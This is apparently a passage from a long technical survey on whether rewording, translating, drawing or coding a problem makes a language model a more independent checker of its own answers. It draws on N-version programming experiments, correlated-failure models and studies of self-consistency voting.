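# Does Changing the Representation Make a Model a More Independent Checker of Its Own Work?

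## What an independent check is and how to measure one

Self-checking, which many papers call self-verification, means asking a language model whether an answer it has just given is right. A program sends the answer back to the same model for review, then either releases it or asks for another, without a human reviewer or a second model. But a model that misunderstood something while answering may misunderstand the same thing while checking. One proposed remedy is to change the form of the material between the two steps by rewording the problem, translating it, drawing it, turning the answer into code or a formal statement, or removing the signs of who wrote it. The change is worth making only if the check then fails on different cases from the ones where the answer failed.

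The generator is the model, or the single call to a model, that produces the answer. The checker, often called a "verifier" in the literature, is the model or call that decides whether the answer is right. A representation is the form in which a problem or an answer reaches the model: its wording, language, modality, notation or attributed author.

A school maths problem shows how the parts fit together. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) takes it from research on how children learn mathematics. Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many one-metre planks can he cut from them? The answer is 8, because each plank yields two and leaves half a metre of waste. The tempting answer is 4 × 2.5 = 10, which would be correct if he were pouring water from four 2.5-litre containers into one-litre bottles.

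Suppose a model answers 10 and a program then prompts it to check. If it checks in text, it rereads its working, confirms that 4 × 2.5 is 10, and passes the answer. If it checks in code, it writes a line that multiplies 4 by 2.5 and divides by 1. The code runs correctly and prints 10, so the answer passes again. If it checks with an image, the result depends on the drawing. Four separate bars marked at every metre show four leftover stubs, and counting only whole pieces gives 8, whereas a single ten-metre bar gives 10. If the same model decides what to draw, the drawing can repeat its misreading.

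Now suppose the generator accounted for the waste but wrote 4 × 2 = 6. The code check catches this arithmetic error, even though the same change of form missed the earlier mistake.

### Solving again and judging

Checkers come in two kinds. One solves the problem again without seeing the first answer, and the program compares the two results. The other reads the problem and the proposed answer, then returns a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies the second kind.

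For a checker that solves the problem again, independence starts from the textbook definition, which Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) apply to pairs of programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Two programs are failure-independent if the probability that both fail a test equals the product of their separate probabilities of failing it. If one program fails 10 tests out of 100 and the other fails 20, chance should give about 10 × 20 / 100 = 2 shared failures. A much larger overlap means that the second program is a poor check on the first. A shared error is one that the generator and checker both make on the same case, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

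A check that compares the answers from two attempts misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer, since any disagreement raises an alarm. Two wrong answers always match on a yes-or-no question, and they often match on open questions too. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models that answer questions about medical images. When a model solved a question again with its earlier wrong answer hidden, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

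The main measure for a checker that judges answers is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts as right. A high rate means the checker is bad but doesn't show that it is dependent, because it may accept wrong answers just as often whoever produced them. A checker is independent, in the sense used here, if it is no more likely to miss an error because the same model made it. Measuring this requires testing the checker on errors from other sources as well as its own model's. How the errors are presented also matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models miss errors in their own output that they catch when the same errors come from outside.

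### The arithmetic of shared errors

Let pA be the share of cases on which solver A is wrong and pB the share on which solver B is wrong. Then

P(both wrong) = pA·pB + φ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is what correlation adds. The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two columns, one for each solver, with 1 for each case the solver gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) defines the correlation between two validators' failures the same way, as their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. Rearranging that definition gives the formula.

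If two solvers are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases. Both are wrong on 12% at φ = 0.5 and on 20% at φ = 1. So at φ = 0.5, the second solver is wrong on 60% of the cases the first got wrong.

With more than two checks, a convenient summary is the effective number of checks: how many fully independent checks would be worth as much as the correlated ones actually run. Take n checks whose errors all have the same variance σ² and correlate at ρ in every pair. The variance of their average error is (σ²/n)·(1+(n−1)ρ). Fully independent checks, m of them, would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

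effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With n = 8 and ρ = 0.5, this is 8/4.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation adding more checks can never raise it above 2.

Correlations of this size are common. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied a rule-based checker that scored groups of eight answers a small model gave to the same prompt. The scoring errors within a group had a correlation of 0.530, so eight scores are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine judge models from seven families, which gives 2.18 effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations for e-commerce labels give about 2.6 effective votes.

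*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is an exact ratio of variances for raw errors only if all the checks have equal error variance. The formula also describes averaging, whereas many systems release an answer only if it passes every check in a row. In those systems, the errors that survive the first check are the ones the checker tends to pass, so each later check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates a case in which half of all answers are wrong, each check passes 30% of wrong answers on average, verdicts on the same wrong answer correlate at 0.3, and no check rejects a right answer. After five checks, 95.3% of the surviving answers are right, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. These figures come from a mathematical model rather than tests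 of a real checker, but the effect requires only that some errors fool the checker more reliably than others.

### What passes the check

Users see only the answers that pass the check, so the error rate among those answers matters more to them than any correlation. Suppose a checker judges 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and accepts 90% of the right ones. Suppose it also accepts 20% of the wrong answers when other authors wrote them, and 70% when it wrote them itself.

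| 1,000 answers, 200 wrong | Answers by other authors | The checker's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers passed | 40 | 140 |
| Share of passed answers that is wrong | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Checker's accuracy | 88% | 78% |

When this checker is tested on other models' answers, its accuracy is 88%, and the tester would expect about one in nineteen of the answers it accepts to be wrong. When it checks its own answers, about one in six of those it accepts are wrong. Testing it on a mix of models' answers does not help much. If six models, including the checker, each contribute the same number of wrong answers, its measured false acceptance rate is about 28%, far below the 70% rate for its own wrong answers. A 70% rate is realistic, since Jin and colleagues measured an average of 71.0% when their models judged their own wrong answers.

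A checker with higher overall accuracy can be worse at rejecting its own wrong answers. Across the 21 post-trained models that Lu and colleagues tested as checkers, models that were better at solving problems tended to be more accurate checkers, but they also accepted wrong answers from themselves and their close relatives more readily. Lu and colleagues propose "verifier gain" as a better measure, defined as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share the generator gets right unaided. In the example, the gain is 14.7 percentage points when the checker judges others' answers and 3.7 when it judges its own. Han concludes that one must measure false acceptance on the generator's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still poor at catching those.

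### Hard cases and a model's own errors

A positive φ is only limited evidence of a special tie between two solvers, because differences in difficulty between cases can also make φ positive. For example, suppose two unrelated solvers face a set of cases, half easy and half hard. Each fails on 5% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, and within each half their failures are independent. Each solver is then wrong on 25% of all cases, so the product rule predicts that both are wrong on 6.25%. The true figure is 10.25%, which gives a φ of 0.21. The idea that varying difficulty makes separate versions fail together goes back to Eckhardt and Lee (1985), who modelled software built in several versions. This effect influences nearly every correlation in this field, and Xin says that the 0.530 may partly reflect pooling easy and hard prompts.

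Kohli tested whether item difficulty explains the correlation between judges' errors. The test grouped items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. If difficulty fully explained the correlation, it would have survived the shuffle, but it fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The test covers only what is hard for people, so an item that every annotator finds obvious and every model gets wrong counts as easy. And because the nine judges were all different models, the correlation that difficulty doesn't explain reflects something models have in common, which is separate from a model's tendency to repeat its own errors.

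A closer measure compares the same model with other models on the same cases. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, and measured each error in powers of ten. On a fixed question, repeated answers by one model scattered independently around that model's average error, with deviations that correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032. Over the whole set of questions, two answers by the same model correlated at 0.906. Both results hold because every answer includes the model's average error on that question, and sampling again changes only the scatter. Two answers by different models correlated at 0.591. Very roughly, 0.591 reflects the error that models share, through hard questions, similar training text or mistakes in the answer key, and the difference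 between 0.591 and 0.906 reflects error specific to the individual model.

Testing whether a checker is biased toward accepting its own errors requires a second model. Suppose model X accepts 70% of its own wrong answers and 50% of model Y's. X may be biased toward its own errors, or its errors may simply be more plausible. Having Y judge both sets can distinguish these explanations. If Y also accepts 70% of X's wrong answers and 50% of its own, X's errors are more plausible to both models, and the results show no bias. If Y instead accepts 50% of X's wrong answers and 70% of its own, each model is biased toward accepting its own errors.

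Jin and colleagues ran this design in full. Each of their six models judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model had written it. A regression then controlled for each checker's overall leniency and the overall plausibility of each generator's answers. All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those two factors predicted. To test whether this was self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above others of equal quality, the researchers had to add right answers to the comparison, because a checker that favours all its own answers has a different fault from one that misses its own mistakes.

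### Why disagreement is not enough

Frequent disagreement between a model's answers to two forms of a problem does not show that one form catches errors made in the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases in text and gets 200 wrong. Given the same cases as images, it repeats those 200 wrong answers and gets another 200 cases wrong because the pictures are hard to read. The two sets of answers differ on a fifth of the cases, but the text answer is right in all of them, so checking it against the image answer produces 200 false alarms and catches no errors.

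So a study should report both the share of wrong answers that the second form overturns and the share of right answers that it overturns. A useful check overturns a much larger share of the wrong answers. Jin and colleagues found only a small difference when they replaced the medical image given to a checker with the most similar other image in the collection. The checker still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers it had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. Changing the image therefore altered about a third of these verdicts, at nearly the same rate for wrong and right answers.

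A difference in appearance is even weaker evidence of independence. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by different models differ more in structure than programs written by one model, but still fail the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Errors of meaning and errors of execution

The planks example above contained two kinds of error, and the code check gave different results for them. Strohmaier and colleagues describe the usual account of how a person solves such a problem, in which the solver pictures the situation from the text, turns that picture into a mathematical model, and only then calculates. An error of meaning is a misreading of the task, the data or a term before any working out begins, such as treating planks like water. An error of execution is a slip in working out a task that the AI model has read correctly,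 such as 4 × 2 = 6.

How often each kind of error occurs depends heavily on the tasks. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a manual review of 583 competition-style problems that one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, had answered wrongly. The review found 185 errors of problem understanding, including 69 misread figures or tables and 53 ignored conditions, compared with 135 errors of arithmetic or algebra and 230 of logic. A problem could fall into more than one class. The two kinds of error are not always easy to separate. The most common single error, with 77 cases, was misapplying a theorem, often one whose conditions did not hold, and a model can do that either by misreading the problem or by reasoning badly about a problem it has read correctly.

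When the mathematics is embedded in a story, errors shift toward formulation, the step from the narrative to the mathematics. In *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026), wrong formulation accounts for roughly 80% of failures in all three models examined. Errors in stronger models may be shifting the same way. In 2025 tests by Strohmaier and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 standard word problems on every one of five attempts, so no calculation error led to a wrong answer. But on a set of classic problems where the real-world context matters or the question makes no sense, o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. Both models are now old, and the exact rates will have changed. Still, if execution improves first, a check that finds only execution errors becomes less useful as models get better.

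A change of form can help in two ways. It can hand part of the work to something that does not make the model's slips, as when an interpreter does the multiplication. It can also make the model reread the problem in a form where it is less likely to repeat its first misreading. The second is harder to arrange because the model usually produces the new form itself, from its own understanding of the old one. The question for rewording, translation, pictures, code, formal statements and disguised authorship is therefore which of these errors, slips or misreadings, each change exposes and which it carries over.

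## What software written in several versions shows about shared failures

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A program that flies an aircraft or shuts down a reactor may contain an undiscovered mistake, and running a second copy doesn't help because the copy contains the same mistake. One answer is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty third.

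Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea of writing software in several versions to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner wrote that the surest check on a calculation is to have separate people do it, and that the check is "still more decisive" if they use different methods. Avizienis developed the modern form of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, starting in 1975, and by 1990 railway switching systems and Airbus flight-control computers used it. The method relies on what he calls a "fundamental conjecture" that teams working independently will rarely put identical faults into their programs.

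### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a stronger form of the conjecture, that the versions' failures are statistically independent. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program in Pascal. The program reads a set of radar points, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. A run counted as a failure if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs was wrong. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs.

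Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs. If failures were independent, two or more programs should have failed together on 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but they did so on 1,255. Contact between students cannot easily explain this, since every group of correlated failures included programs from both universities.

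Voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate to 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the rate for one program. But if programs this reliable had failed independently, at least two of the three would have failed together on only about 0.00015% of inputs. The real sets failed more than twenty times as often as that.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis rejected the experiment as a test of his method. He said it measured a "casual programming process" and the skills of classroom programmers, because it lacked UCLA's documented rules for isolating teams and controlling their messages. He and his former students also said that the programs had received too little testing and that the task was too small to allow variety. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

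Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had followed the published method, with 3,000 miles between some of the programmers. Their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The six-language study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Counting identical faults can miss shared failures, because many of the coincident failures in the launch experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. The six-language study's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less to vary. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 other programs and also found that failures were not independent.

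The reply is convincing on the narrow point at issue, that nobody may assume independence. But one objection matters more for checking than it did for flight control. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority were wrong in any way. Knight and Leveson replied that on this view a program that aborted on every run would be perfectly reliable. A flight computer has to produce an output, but a check that compares answers only has to raise an alarm when they differ, so counts of coincident failures can overstate what it would miss. The counts for the launch problem did not, since the results were the same when the vote was repeated separately on each of the 241 outputs, where two wrong values always match.

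Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives another reason for caution about the size of the effect. The launch specification combines many conditions with "or", which makes the result true if any one of them is true. A wrong value for one condition therefore stays hidden unless all the others are false. This masking makes two programs' errors surface on the same inputs even if the errors inside them are independent. If the correct output is false on a tenth of inputs, visible errors coincide about ten times as often as they would by chance. Bishop suggests the launch problem could be something of a worst case. Masking cannot fully explain the shared failures, though, because inertial navigation programs also failed together and have little scope for it.

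### One specification in three notations

In an experiment published in 1983, Kelly and Avizienis varied the representation of the task itself. Programmers wrote 18 versions of an airport scheduler from three specifications, one in OBJ (a formal algebraic language), one in PDL (a semi-formal design language) and one in English. According to figures that Knight and Leveson collected, the average program failed on 27% of 100 test inputs, and the average set of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 20%. The small improvement is weak evidence of shared failures, because a vote among three independent programs that each failed 27% of the time would still fail on about 18% of inputs. The averages also don't separate votes within one notation from votes across notations, so they can't show whether the notation mattered.

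A deeper problem was that one person wrote all three specifications, which Avizienis describes as "derived together". A later critic objected that this made their independence only syntactic. The notations differed, but all three relied on the same understanding of the scheduler, so anything the writer had misunderstood would be wrong in each. Likewise, when a model restates a problem for itself in a new notation, any error in its interpretation would carry over.

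Testing also tends to miss misunderstandings of this kind. In one experiment on reactor protection that Bishop reviews, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The tests had removed most of the design and coding faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a similar pattern among 20 programs. Seven faults appeared in more than one version. Only two of these were difficult to detect, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

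Teams working from the same text do not always misread it in the same way. In another reactor project, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every remaining fault came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program each, and only two appeared in two programs, because the teams had resolved the ambiguities differently. Bishop concludes that formal notation helped by making specifications more complete and less ambiguous. Using several notations side by side had a less clear benefit and risked producing specifications that did not mean the same thing.

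### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model gives the general rule behind the earlier example of easy and hard cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain it in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). In the model, writing a program amounts to drawing one from all the programs that a given way of working could produce, each with its own probability of being drawn. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x.

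Now draw two programs independently. On a particular input, the probability that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². At this stage the programs are independent: for a known x, learning that one fails says nothing about the other. But the next input in real use is unknown, so one has to average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance. The last step rearranges the definition of variance. E[θ]² is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent, as the product rule assumes. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so the two programs usually fail together more often than the product rule predicts, because a failure by one is a sign that the input is hard.

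Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.01 for 90% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 10%. The average program then fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.059² = 0.35% of inputs. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times as high. When the first program fails, the second also fails 43% of the time.

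Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent programs would. In the example, method B has the same two levels of difficulty as A, and 10% of inputs are again hard, but the overlap between its hard inputs and A's varies.

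| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence | Share of A's failures that B repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.51% | 7.2 times | 43% |
| Half | 1.31% | 3.8 times | 22% |
| One tenth | 0.35% | 1.0 times | 6% |
| None | 0.11% | 0.3 times | 2% |

Most of the benefit comes well before failures become independent. Moving half of the hard inputs cuts joint failures almost in half, although they are still nearly four times as common as they would be if failures were independent.

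Negative covariance does occur. Bishop describes pairs of faults in the reactor programs where one program's fault always produced a 1 when it took effect and the other's always produced a 0. The correct value is either 1 or 0, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong on the same input. But Littlewood and colleagues currently see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application without measuring it.

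A different method also has to be good enough, because a weak independent check can miss more than a strong correlated one. Since (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, θA·θB is never more than the average of θA² and θB², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. But it can fail together more often than two programs written by the better method. Suppose B fails on 60% of inputs regardless of how hard they are for A. Its covariance with A is zero, yet both fail on 0.059 × 0.6 = 3.5% of inputs, compared with 2.5% for two programs written by method A.

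### Repeated calls and new representations

The statistical model fits repeated calls to a language model better than it fits human teams. For a fixed language model and prompt, θ(x) is the probability that one call gets case x wrong, and separate calls are independent draws. Asking again keeps the same θ, so the variance term applies in full. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results, described above, have this form.

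A new representation, such as a rewording or a translation into code, may change which cases the model finds hard. It helps to the extent that those cases change. If the model misunderstands the same term in every form, the same cases will still be hard.

This assumes that the second call starts from the original problem. Often it starts from something the first call produced, such as a translation or a drawing. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the model to versions with such a common influence. Even on a single known input, the probability that both fail is then θA(x)·θB(x) plus a covariance due to the influence. Suppose a model misreads the planks problem half the time. Two separate calls both misread it 25% of the time. If the second call works from a picture that the first drew, and the picture always follows the first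 call's reading, both are wrong 50% of the time.

Influence can also be used to make versions differ. Salako and Strigini discuss requiring two teams to use different algorithms, in the hope that their mistakes will fall on different inputs. The equivalent for a model would be to tell the checker which method the generator used and forbid the checker from using it.

### The launch experiment with coding agents

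In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch experiment with AI agents, which can use tools and correct their own code as they write it. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to be tested on the million inputs.

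Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. One bad program makes this ratio look much milder than the tenfold excess of 1986. It failed on 10,469 inputs and would share about 85 of those failures with other programs by chance alone. Without it, the expected number falls to about 30, while the observed number is still at least 419.

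Changing the programming language made little difference to which inputs the programs failed on. A correlation can be calculated only for pairs in which both programs failed at least once, which left 146 cross-language pairs. In 81 of them (55%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. For the 64 same-language pairs that met this condition, the published counts imply 40 exact matches (63%). The only grouping that fits all these counts has 16 programs (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) failing on the same 419 inputs.

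The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. The smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that they do not fit in a circle of radius 6. This is close to an error of meaning, because the model chose the wrong circle before it wrote the formula. Translating the formula into Rust would not correct that choice.

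In the terms of the model, the 419 inputs are hard in all three languages. Four of the 13 Pascal programs, four of the 18 Python programs and eight of the 17 Rust programs failed on them, 16 in all. A second program's value as a check depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistake. When one of these 16 programs is paired at random with another in the same language, the partner also failed on these inputs 33% of the time on average. For a partner in another language, the figure is 31%. With so few programs, that gap is too small to count as a difference. Neither figure is specific to a model checking its own program, since most of these partners came from other models.

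A smaller group of failures shows how changing the form of a calculation can introduce errors. Programs by one Gemini model tested an angle's complement instead of the angle itself. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the launch specification compares numbers with a tolerance, and the tests gave different results close to the threshold.

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible sets of three programs and let each set vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for sets of three, and 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But voting removed only about a quarter of the failures due to the shared mistake. Those 419 shared failures contributed about 140 to the mean for single programs and about 107 after voting. The contribution of all other failures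 fell from about 248 to 24, as voting removed most of those peculiar to one or two programs, including nearly all those of the very bad one.

### Comparing language, prompt and model

The launch experiment used a single task. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust), using three kinds of prompt. One asked only for a program, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among sets of three and five programs.

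Each vote was scored by the share of the possible gain it achieved. For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems, a vote with independent failures would solve 95%, and the real vote solves 91%, then the share is 3/7, or 0.43. Across all sets, the share was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five. The table compares sets whose members had the same prompt, language or model with sets that mixed them.

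| Varied factor | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Mixing prompts adds 0.02 or 0.03, mixing languages adds 0.07, and mixing models adds 0.17 to 0.20. The sets from one model are the most relevant to self-checking. These sets could include different languages and prompts, so most will have mixed both, yet they achieved only about a quarter of the gain. A model that rewrites its program in another language gets some protection, but much less than it would get from another model's program.

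The study's independence benchmark is calculated as if all the tests for a problem were equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from the variance in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. That makes 0.43 a weaker measure of the habits the models share, but matters less for comparing same and mixed sets. The models were also mostly small or are now old, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which limits how far the results generalize. However, contest problems have precise specifications with one correct behaviour, and vaguer tasks would give models more chances to misread them in the same way.

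The small effect of programming language agrees with older experiments. Bishop's review found that the choice of language had little effect on how often programmers made common mistakes in specification or design. The Shape of Code likewise argues that mistakes and assumptions in the new launch programs tend to be independent of language. A language can prevent particular slips, and Bishop notes that strongly typed languages such as Ada seemed to produce fewer faults overall. But the language has much less influence on how the programmer or model understands the task.

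Nogueira and colleagues looked for such causes by reading roughly 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. In one problem, programs had to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored where the values lay. Two programs with the same wrong idea still disagree on any input where only one of them fails, so comparing them can catch some errors. When they agree, though, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct, since both may have ignored the layout.

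Better individual programs can also matter more than variety. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of the problems for which the researchers could form sets, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Some of the least correlated pairs achieved more of their possible gain, but none outperformed the best single model.

All these experiments ran different programs on the same input. In 1988, Ammann and Knight instead took programs from the original launch experiment and, when one failed, ran it again on a slightly altered input. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The program rarely failed again if the fault affected only isolated inputs, but nearly always did if the fault affected a whole region of similar inputs.

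## Asking the same model again, in the same words and in other words

The simplest way to check a language model's answer is to ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. It can change because the model picks each word at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it picks other words more often.

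Asking again in the same form is the baseline for judging any change of form, whether a reworded question or a redrawn chart. If three answers to a reworded question reveal no more errors than another three answers to the original, the rewording has added nothing.

### Voting on repeated answers

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced a method called self-consistency. A program asks the model the same question several times, and the model reasons its way to an answer each time. The program then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

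In the planks problem, the right answer is 8, and treating planks like water gives 10. Suppose a model answers 8 on 55% of calls and 10 on 25%, and makes arithmetic slips on the other 20% that give many different numbers. A vote among many calls is right more often than a single call. It almost always returns 8, because 10 is less common and the slips are spread over many answers. Now suppose the model misreads the problem more often, answering 10 on 50% of calls and 8 on 35%. A large vote then almost always returns 10, even though a single call is still right 35% of the time.

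*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a short proof of the general rule. Let K be the number of answers drawn, A the number of different answers the model might give, and γ the gap in probability between the most common answer and the next. The vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2)

This probability approaches 1 as K grows. The formula does not depend on which answer is right, so more votes make the model's most probable answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

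*Odds Law* (2026) gives the matching result for a whole set of questions. With enough votes, the majority is wrong on exactly those questions where a single call is right less than half the time. Suppose a model is right on 90% of calls for 80 questions and on 30% of calls for another 20. One call per question gets 78 right on average. A very large vote gets 80, because it gains 8 on the first group and loses 6 on the second. If single calls were right more than half the time on every question, a large enough vote would get all 100 right, however strongly the errors correlated across questions. The effective number of checks therefore measures how quickly a vote settles on an answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

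Voting also has less room to improve results than it once did. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that the method suited weaker models, whose answers varied widely, and that newer models solve many of the same problems reliably on the first attempt.

### Errors that repeat every time

A program can also repeat a question just to detect errors, accepting the first answer if further answers match it. This misses any error that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call the extreme case a self-consistent error. They take the model's answer at temperature zero, draw 15 more at temperature 0.5, and apply the term when all 16 are wrong and mean the same thing. To compare meanings, they use a model trained to recognise when one statement implies another, and count two answers as equivalent if each implies the other.

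The definition is strict, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8 will give it in all 15 samples only about 4% of the time. Even at 0.95, this happens only 46% of the time. Most errors in this class are therefore ones the model repeats almost every time.

Tan and colleagues counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. The models date from 2024 and the questions have short factual answers, so the trend may not hold for current models or longer tasks.

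The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors. The score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how widely the meanings of repeated answers spread) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
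| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier reading the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus activations from a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The definition largely explains the first row. An error that never varies looks more consistent than the average right answer, so a detector that treats consistency as a sign of correctness can do worse than chance. The second row is more informative because the definition doesn't require a model to rate these errors as true. A model judging its own answer is also worse at spotting the errors it repeats.

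Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, investigated why a model's wrong answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The model may favour one wrong answer to each question, so that independent calls often give it, or the calls may depend on each other in some further way. They ran five open models on four-option graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and on competition mathematics (AIME), collecting four batches of 32 answers per question. They used three batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer, simulated independent draws at those rates, and compared the simulated draws with the fourth batch.

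The simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement in batches where a wrong answer won. Simulated agreement was 1.00 to 1.06 times the real figure, and the researchers attribute the small excess to the method of estimation. Repeated calls to these models thus behave like tosses of one loaded coin, so more calls show more clearly which answer a model tends to give without changing that tendency.

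### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects repeated errors. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can run with reasoning switched on or off. Both settings use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The wider study also compared six further models or modes, and eight answers to each of 1,171 problems gave 74,944 samples in total.

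Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's wrong answers to a problem are 10, 10, 10, 7 and 12, they form ten pairs, three of which match, so the measure is 0.3. The table gives the average over problems with at least two wrong answers.

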